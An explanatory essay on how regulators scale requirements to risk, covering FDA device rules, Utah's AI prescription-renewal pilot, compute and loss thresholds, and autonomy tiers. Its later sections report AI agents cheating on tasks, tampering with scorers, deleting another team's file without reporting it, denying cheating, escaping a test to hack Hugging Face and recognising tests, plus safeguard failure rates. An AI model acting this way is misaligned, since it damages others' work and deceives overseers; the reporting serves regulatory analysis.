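Regulators can also reduce requirements when they have learned enough about a type of device. FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, as a Class III device. In January 2020, it moved this kind of software, which it calls medical image analyzers, to Class II. Makers could then file a 510(k) instead of seeking premarket approval.

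FDA's process for moving a device type to a lower risk class is the closest existing model for letting requirements fall as evidence grows, and its conditions are fairly strict. FDA needs new, valid scientific evidence about the device type. It must conclude that general and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and it must publish a proposed order for comment before deciding. For image analyzers, FDA dropped the heavier review process but kept the requirement for performance evidence. The special controls still include a detailed description of the algorithm and tests of whether the software helps people read images better.

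The software's role also has to stay the same. FDA's two decades of experience were with software that marks areas for a clinician who also reads the image. If a company removed the clinician, it would have a different type of device and couldn't use the lower class. Under the factory rules for inspecting parts, a good record likewise counts only while production is steady. But the factory rewards a particular supplier, while reclassification covers a whole type of device, including products from companies with no record, which is a good reason to keep testing each product's performance.

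FDA can also move a device into a higher risk class. In 2016, after years of reported injuries, it moved surgical mesh for transvaginal repair of pelvic organ prolapse from Class II to Class III. Three years later, it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh for that use.

### The request to exempt radiology AI

The next step down from a 510(k) is no premarket review. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned FDA in October 2025 to take that step for four types of software, including the image analyzers that FDA had moved out of Class III in 2020. The change would have let a maker that already had one cleared product launch similar ones without a 510(k), Radiology Business reported in *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

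In return, makers would have had to monitor their products after release, disclose more about them and train users. The products would have stayed in Class II and remained subject to inspections, complaint handling and recalls, according to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*. Harrison.ai said this would get useful tools to American patients sooner while keeping suitable safeguards.

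On 1 April 2026, FDA rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey describes its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. FDA argued that one clearance doesn't show that a company will develop its next product well. For one type of software, it had put every 510(k) submission over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those makers already had an authorised product. A hold can simply mean that FDA wants more information, so the holds may reflect strict reviewers as well as poor testing, but they still count against the claim that experienced makers no longer need a review.

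The other main dispute was whether radiologists would notice if the software went wrong. Since 1998, FDA has generally exempted a Class II device only if users can spot a harmful change before it hurts anyone, or if such a change wouldn't add much risk. In its petition, Harrison.ai assumed a high catch rate c, arguing that radiologists could see errors by looking at the images. FDA disagreed, replying that a doctor reading a mammogram often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

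Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The radiological society RSNA said that it would have covered entirely new products as well as small improvements, and that developers had trained most imaging models on retrospective data alone. The American College of Radiology listed conditions for an exemption, such as limits on which makers qualify and continued participation in outside monitoring, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*. Both groups had opposed a broader exemption that the outgoing US health secretary proposed in January 2021, Diagnostic Imaging reported in *Radiology Groups Push HHS to Reject Proposal for Permanent De-Regulation*.

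### Software changes approved in advance

FDA suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans instead of an exemption. Normally, a maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software that could improve every month. With a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and updates that follow the plan then need no new submission.

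Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and FDA finished its guidance on them for AI two years later. The company with the lung cancer software might plan to retrain it on scans from new machines and release the new version only if it finds at least as many cancers as before, with no more false alarms. The plan could not cover removing the radiologist, because the device has to keep its intended use. The plan therefore lets the company increase the software's capability without a new review, but not its autonomy, which is a sensible limit.

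A weakness is that a maker might try many updates against the same test. If an update that makes the software worse has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker that tries 20 such updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A good plan should limit how often the maker can reuse its test scans and require the maker to monitor performance after each release. Under its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA would ask makers of AI devices for more information about performance in different patient groups and monitoring in use, so the agency was expecting more of makers while making updates easier.

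### Lighter rules for clinical decision support

Since 2016, US law has not counted software that advises clinicians as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement. It must also let them review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

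In 2022, FDA took the third condition to mean that software had to offer a list of options. Critics said this forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" even where medical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). In January 2026, FDA relaxed its position and now won't enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

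FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said the aim of the change was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger, two lawyers who advise device makers, agree in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. But they question whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety, since software that nobody has properly validated could give doctors misleading risk scores. They also note that FDA made the change without asking for public comment.

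Under the new policy, regulation still depends on how much time a clinician has to disagree with the software. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can qualify for the lighter treatment. If it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device, because a hurried doctor is more likely to accept its answer unchecked. FDA also considers how automated the software is. Any software that reads the scan itself stays regulated, including the lung cancer tool in all three of its roles.

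The industry's complaint about lists seems fair, since adding worse recommendations to a good one doesn't protect anyone. The policy's weaker part is its reliance on what the maker intends clinicians to do. If doctors check the software's recommendations less as it builds up a good record, the maker's intention hasn't changed, so the software stays outside the device rules just as people come to rely on it most.

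The day after it relaxed this guidance, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The 2017 guidance had used the international matrix to recommend more independent review of the evidence in higher-risk categories.

### Proposed changes in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 tightened the rules for medical AI. The Act treats a device as high-risk if its class requires an outside review under the Medical Device Regulation and it either is an AI system or uses AI for a safety function. Makers of high-risk devices have extra duties, including on training data, record keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2027.

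The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties until as late as August 2028, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. A month later, it proposed larger changes to the device rules. The high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices, although the Commission could add similar ones through device law. Some software would move to a lower class, and makers could use plans for software changes similar to those used in the United States. Both proposals needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

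The Commission argued that overlapping rules make devices slower and more expensive to certify, and that patients suffer when makers give up on the European market. The counterargument is that device law was not written for machine-learning software, and a maker can satisfy a general duty to manage risk without examining closely who is missing from its training data. Removing a duplicate audit is easy to justify, but whether the December proposal does only that depends on which AI duties the Commission would restore.

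### Prescription renewals without a doctor

The most far-reaching relaxation so far is a trial that the US state of Utah began in January 2026, in which a chatbot made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. It can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, and it passes difficult cases to a doctor.

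Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refills has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The company checks 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports and lets the state end the arrangement at any time.

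Supporters think the old rule does harm. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that difficulty getting the prescription causes about 30% of the problem. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing laws, attributes most of the opposition to health workers' economic fears.

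Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial of AI prescription renewals from the news and called for its immediate suspension. In Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania doesn't object to AI prescribing but told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the board that doctors were reviewing every renewal. This is true of the first phase, but the reply doesn't address the later phases.

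In the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first didn't approve, and at least one of the two approved 97% of all recommended renewals. The 97% figure makes the software look better than it should, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. Doctors thought 31% of the chatbot's refusals were too cautious.

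State officials told the board that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. This claim of human parity is about agreement, not patients' health. The reviewers judged each case from the information the chatbot had collected. If the chatbot failed to ask about ulcer symptoms, a doctor might agree with its decision to approve a blood thinner.

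The number of cases reviewed also matters. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), doctors were to review the first 250 patients. By the rule of three, even if those reviews found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit.

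Utah has also tightened the trial since it began by taking a drug for irregular heartbeats off the list, arranging an outside evaluation, and setting up a working group with the licensing board. But it is also expanding the programme. In October 2026, it approved three more trials that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

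FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot as of July. Doctronic regards its service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts told Perrone that it is a device and that FDA should regulate it. Lee and colleagues foresaw the same confusion for highly autonomous surgical robots. One of the long-term models Utah is considering borrows from medical training, with FDA evaluating an AI before it served a "digital residency" under state supervision.

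Reducing checks in phases is reasonable. But Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found it too cautious. If the company does this, the 91% agreement will apply only to the older, more cautious version, and doctors should go back to reviewing every renewal until the new version has its own record.

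## How well capability stands in for risk

Regulators of cars, drones and medical devices can base the amount of evidence they require on what the machine will be used for. A general-purpose AI model can be used for anything from writing birthday poems to running a company's servers, and nobody knows all its uses when training starts. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate these models needed something they could measure in advance, and several chose training compute, the number of operations used to train a model.

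A compute threshold is an amount of training compute that triggers extra duties for the developer. It works only if more compute makes a model more capable and a more capable model is more dangerous. Evidence from late 2026 casts doubt on both assumptions.

### The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

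For scale, one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Running at full speed for about a year, a thousand of them would reach 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand would reach 10²⁶.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds based on training compute mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, the companies that supply the computers can check the figure, and small firms can't afford enough compute to be affected. They also cite scaling laws, the measured relationships between the compute used in training and how well a model predicts text. Better prediction usually goes with greater capability. They link capability to risk partly by assuming, as the case for rising requirements does, that people will use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily.

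They don't think a regulator should choose safeguards by counting operations. The operations threshold is meant as a first filter that requires the developer to tell the regulator about the model and test it. The tests would then help decide which safeguards the model needs, for example by showing whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that triggers extra duties. That level depends on the ability needed to cause a given harm and need not be at human parity.

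### Capable models below the threshold

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in a 2024 essay that compute is a poor guide to capability. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a Cohere primer based on the essay, notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a program that recognised cats in images. A year later, researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Developers can also improve a model with cleaner data, a better design or further training. Cohere lists small models that outperformed much larger ones, including Llama-3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B. These examples compare the number of parameters (the values a model learns), not compute, so they are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they appear.

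Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose, which is to select models for better tests, so a crude filter is acceptable. That seems right for harmless models above the threshold, because the tests can clear them, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below it, which never reach the tests.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could therefore miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵. It believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change would probably affect its own models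 most. That makes the proposal more credible than one that mainly burdened competitors.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. In that case the American threshold would cover the most capable models but miss those just behind them, which is less alarming but still not what a regulator would want.

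Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved each year, it would fall to a tenth in a little over three years. The lower threshold would then miss the same kind of model that the old one misses today. Heim and Koessler expected this problem and wanted regulators to update the threshold. But as the cost of reaching a fixed threshold falls, smaller companies will also start to cross it, so regulators might have reasons both to raise it and to lower it.

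Another weakness is that much of the improvement now comes after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that AI laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶. They still recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later training typically used about 1% as much. Under the EU's law, regulators should count both, which looks like the better choice now that developers do far more training after pretraining.

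A threshold on one training run also leaves out most of what a company does with its computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Part of the rest goes to experiments, some of which produce methods that let the next model reach the same capability with less compute.

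### Pachocki's common limits and Kaplan's reply

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recommends tracking perplexity, a measure closer to capability. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. A lower loss means better prediction, regardless of how much compute the developer used.

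Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people had made concrete, pre-agreed progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data. This is a rising requirement because each increase in capability has to wait for better assurance, and it doesn't mention human performance.

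The first limit might be close. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own losses. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines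 many tests into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's, but losses can be compared within a company. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but differed by 22 points in capability. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, but not the most.

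Loss is also easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, whereas making a finished model look less capable would mean selling a worse product or lying about it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model. Even honest companies would have to agree on how to compare figures, because Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss for each piece.

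Ivanov's evidence is more systematic than Kaplan's table of examples. He compared 19 open-weight models and found that loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in capability. At a fixed loss, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same holds at the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

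Loss is a fairly good proxy, but it misses the effects of some training. It would probably become a worse proxy once it was used as a limit, because developers would put more effort into the training it doesn't measure. Kaplan worries that this could make models less safe as well as let developers evade the limit. Anthropic trains with thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways.

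According to Faisal, Kaplan would keep tracking loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. This is better than relying on loss alone, but it loses some of the advantage of measuring early because the capability score is available only after training. Kinniment and colleagues also found that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

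### What capability leaves out

Even if regulators could measure capability perfectly, they would know only part of what determines harm. Harm also depends on the job people give the system, who can use it and with what tools, and how it behaves when it could do something harmful. In the formula for expected harm, these factors affect N, c, s and part of p. Cohere similarly objects that a model's risks depend on its setting and on how much work went into making it safe.

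Behaviour is the easiest of these to compare across models. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

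In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages results over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and that models anyone can download from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

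A regulator who assumed that more capable models cheat more would have got this list roughly backwards. The companies with the strongest models had the seven lowest rates. Among those models, capability also predicted little. Fable 5.2 scored two points higher than Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's capability index and cheated equally often, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than both and cheated least. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so small differences in capability mean little.)

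Kaplan has similar evidence from within one company. Anthropic ran automated checks for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through the later stages of training together, and scored each one, with lower scores being better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests and may have behaved better for that reason.

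### Why a behaviour score can't replace it

Ranking models by behaviour instead of capability would give results that depend on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A low rate of misbehaviour in one company's scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different kind of work.

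More importantly, none of these rates measures how much harm a model could do in the worst case. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated corporate network. The network's builders had reviewed its security and had not planted any way in, and the testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

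The model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests can also do things that many models can't. If a weak agent cheats in 62.8% of runs and each incident costs $1,000, while a strong one cheats in 0.8% of runs and each incident costs $1 million, the average cost per run is $628 for the weak agent and $8,000 for the strong one. These costs are invented, and most cheating by a strong model would be far less serious than the worst it could do. Still, a regulator who knows only how often each model misbehaves can't tell which one needs more assurance.

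Safeguards reduce the danger from misuse, though less than their failure rates suggest. In Gray Swan's test of attempts to get help with biological weapons, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed on 2.9% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's on 6.2%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times with GPT-6.2 Astra would have an even chance of getting past its safeguards at least once, and someone who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can block an account after the first few attempts. The number of attempts a user can make may therefore matter more than the difference between the two models.

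### Capability and the worst case

Supporters of capability thresholds can accept all of this. Their best reply is that capability limits how much harm a model can do. Safety cases based on a model's inability to cause serious harm rest on the same idea. Developers can also measure capability before release, but they learn how people use a model only afterwards. A regulator who has to decide early should therefore pay most attention to the worst a model could do.

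This is a good argument for using capability to decide which models to examine, but it doesn't show that less capable models are safe. Low capability limits harm only when the harm depends on the model's own abilities. A simple program connected to a chemical valve can kill people. For narrow systems, the job determines the worst outcome, so low capability is no reassurance. For general-purpose models, what they can do outside their job may matter more.

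In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, InternetUA reports. Their assigned job was harmless, so a classification based on the job alone would have rated them as low risk, but their abilities let them cause harm outside it. McCandlish argued that the incident fell outside the rules because of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家.

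The incident also complicates the claim that developers can safely measure capability before release, because the measurement was part of what went wrong. A developer needs some assurance before it tests a strong model, at least that the test environment can contain it, so a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale starts too late.

Behaviour can also be partly measured before release, as Gray Swan's tests and Anthropic's audits do. But models can recognise tests, so good results deserve less trust than evidence that a model lacks an ability. With that reservation, it makes sense to examine more capable models more thoroughly, and to base what the developer must fix on a model's behaviour and use.

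### Problems with a single autonomy scale

Autonomy seems a natural second measure because it describes how much freedom people have given the system. Many schemes put it on a single scale, from a tool that only advises to a system that acts alone, but engineers have long criticised such scales. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to stop defining levels of autonomy and instead consider how people and machines divide each part of a task.

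A system can be highly automated in one part of a task and not in another. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave separate scales to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Lung cancer software that recommends a diagnosis, for example, does all the analysis and none of the treatment. An average of its levels would describe neither the analysis nor the treatment, and would hide the step from analysis to choosing an action, where Onnasch and colleagues found that people were most likely to struggle when the automation failed.

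The word "autonomy" also covers different things. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A drone that flies a fixed route for a week without maintenance is self-sufficient but hardly directs itself. A research agent that chooses its own goals but needs help at every password page is self-directed but not self-sufficient. It is unclear which should count as more autonomous.

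A single level can also depend on a label or an assumption. Car makers can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by leaving the driver nominally in charge, and researchers have put similar surgical robots at different levels. An AI agent's permissions often vary by action. For example, a company may let a coding agent edit files freely but require approval before it changes a live website. One level can't describe both the hundreds of edits nobody reads and the approval step, which is the most important check.

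Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest profiling an AI agent by its autonomy, its generality, the complexity of its goals, and its efficacy, meaning how much it can affect its surroundings. A profile is harder to write into law than a single number, but a regulator can use it to see which property creates the risk.

### Schemes that combine several factors

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed sorting AI systems into risk tiers by how many of three properties they are strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, sets out the tiers in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

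| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use, possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case with strict limits on major harm, plus requirements such as a shutdown switch |
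| RT-4 | Also exceeds a compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Counting strong properties is a sensible way to find systems that could act effectively in many settings without supervision. It separates them from systems like a chess program, which is strong in one property and needs little assurance. But most of the tiers take no account of what a system is for. The prohibition at RT-4 also depends on a compute limit of 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ operations a second when the model runs, and Anthropic's disclosure has called this kind of count into question. Companies have already built frontier models with less than a tenth of the training limit.

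The review procedure that Zheng and colleagues describe uses an agent's capability score only to set the maximum autonomy it can have. An agent has to be capable enough to deserve autonomy, but once it has that autonomy, its mistakes can do more harm and its owner needs better evidence. Adding the capability score to the other scores would confuse the case for autonomy with the need for evidence.

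A regulator could also combine training compute with the number of users, as Heim and Koessler suggest, to catch the most widely used models as well as the most capable ones. The user count isn't available before release, so it couldn't replace compute as the first filter, but it would let regulators raise requirements as more people used a model.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) safety argument instead of a calculated tier. A developer has to weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns, connect evidence about the model with evidence about the whole system and the people around it, and follow long-established principles such as matching effort to risk. The same structure covers narrow software and general-purpose models, but developers of general-purpose models also have to address hazardous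 behaviour that could emerge from the models' wider abilities. This approach handles unusual systems better than a table does. However, it needs skilled reviewers, and two of them could reach different conclusions about the same system, whereas anyone can check whether a number exceeds 10²⁵.

AI Assurance Levels instead describe how far outsiders can trust what a developer tells them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones, and think AAL-3 and AAL-4 need more research.

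These levels measure how rigorous the assurance is. JARUS makes a similar distinction for drones, separating how well a parachute works from how sure anyone is that it works. A company could have an excellent safety record but only AAL-1 assurance, or it could have a rigorous audit that finds serious problems. The levels therefore complement a risk tier, and a regulator could require a higher assurance level as the risk tier rises.

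### Classifying an insulin pump and an isolated model

A capability ranking would place an insulin pump and a frontier AI model that searches for mathematical proofs at opposite ends. The pump measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the dose every few minutes with a simple formula. It can do almost nothing else, but a large overdose could kill the patient overnight. The AI model searches for days at a time on computers with no network connection, and its only output goes to a program that checks each proof.

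Combining scores into one number works badly here. Suppose a regulator scores capability, autonomy and consequences from 1 to 5. The pump gets 1, 5 and 5, and the isolated model gets 5, 5 and 1. The two tie whether the regulator adds the scores (11), multiplies them (25) or takes the highest (5), so the regulator would treat them alike even though they can go wrong in very different ways.

The Future of Life Institute's tiers separate the pump from the isolated model, but not in a way that reflects the danger of ordinary use. The pump is strong in autonomy at most, so it falls in RT-1, where it might need a safety case. If officials decided that a simple formula isn't really autonomous, the pump would drop to RT-0 and need nothing under this scheme, and patients would depend on medical device law. The isolated model is strong in all three properties, so it falls in RT-3, or RT-4 if its training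 used more than 10²⁷ operations. Its isolation doesn't change the tier, though the developer could use it in the safety case to argue that the risk of major harm is low.

The BIG argument would start from what could hurt someone. For the pump, that is a wrong dose, so its maker would need evidence about sensor faults and software errors, a separate limit on how much insulin the pump can deliver, and an alarm that wakes the patient. Better performance on other tasks would be irrelevant. For the isolated model, wrong proofs hardly matter because the checker rejects them. The developer would need evidence that the isolation works, that nobody can connect the computers to a network unnoticed, and that the model can't exploit a flaw in the checker.

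The isolated model's low score for consequences is therefore a safety claim, and it becomes harder to support as the model gets better at finding ways out. If the developer replaces the model with a stronger version on the same computers, the job and the users stay the same, but the old evidence about the isolation may no longer be enough. By contrast, a pump maker that improves its dosing formula has to show that the new formula is safe, but the old evidence about the dose limit and alarm still holds because they work as they did before.
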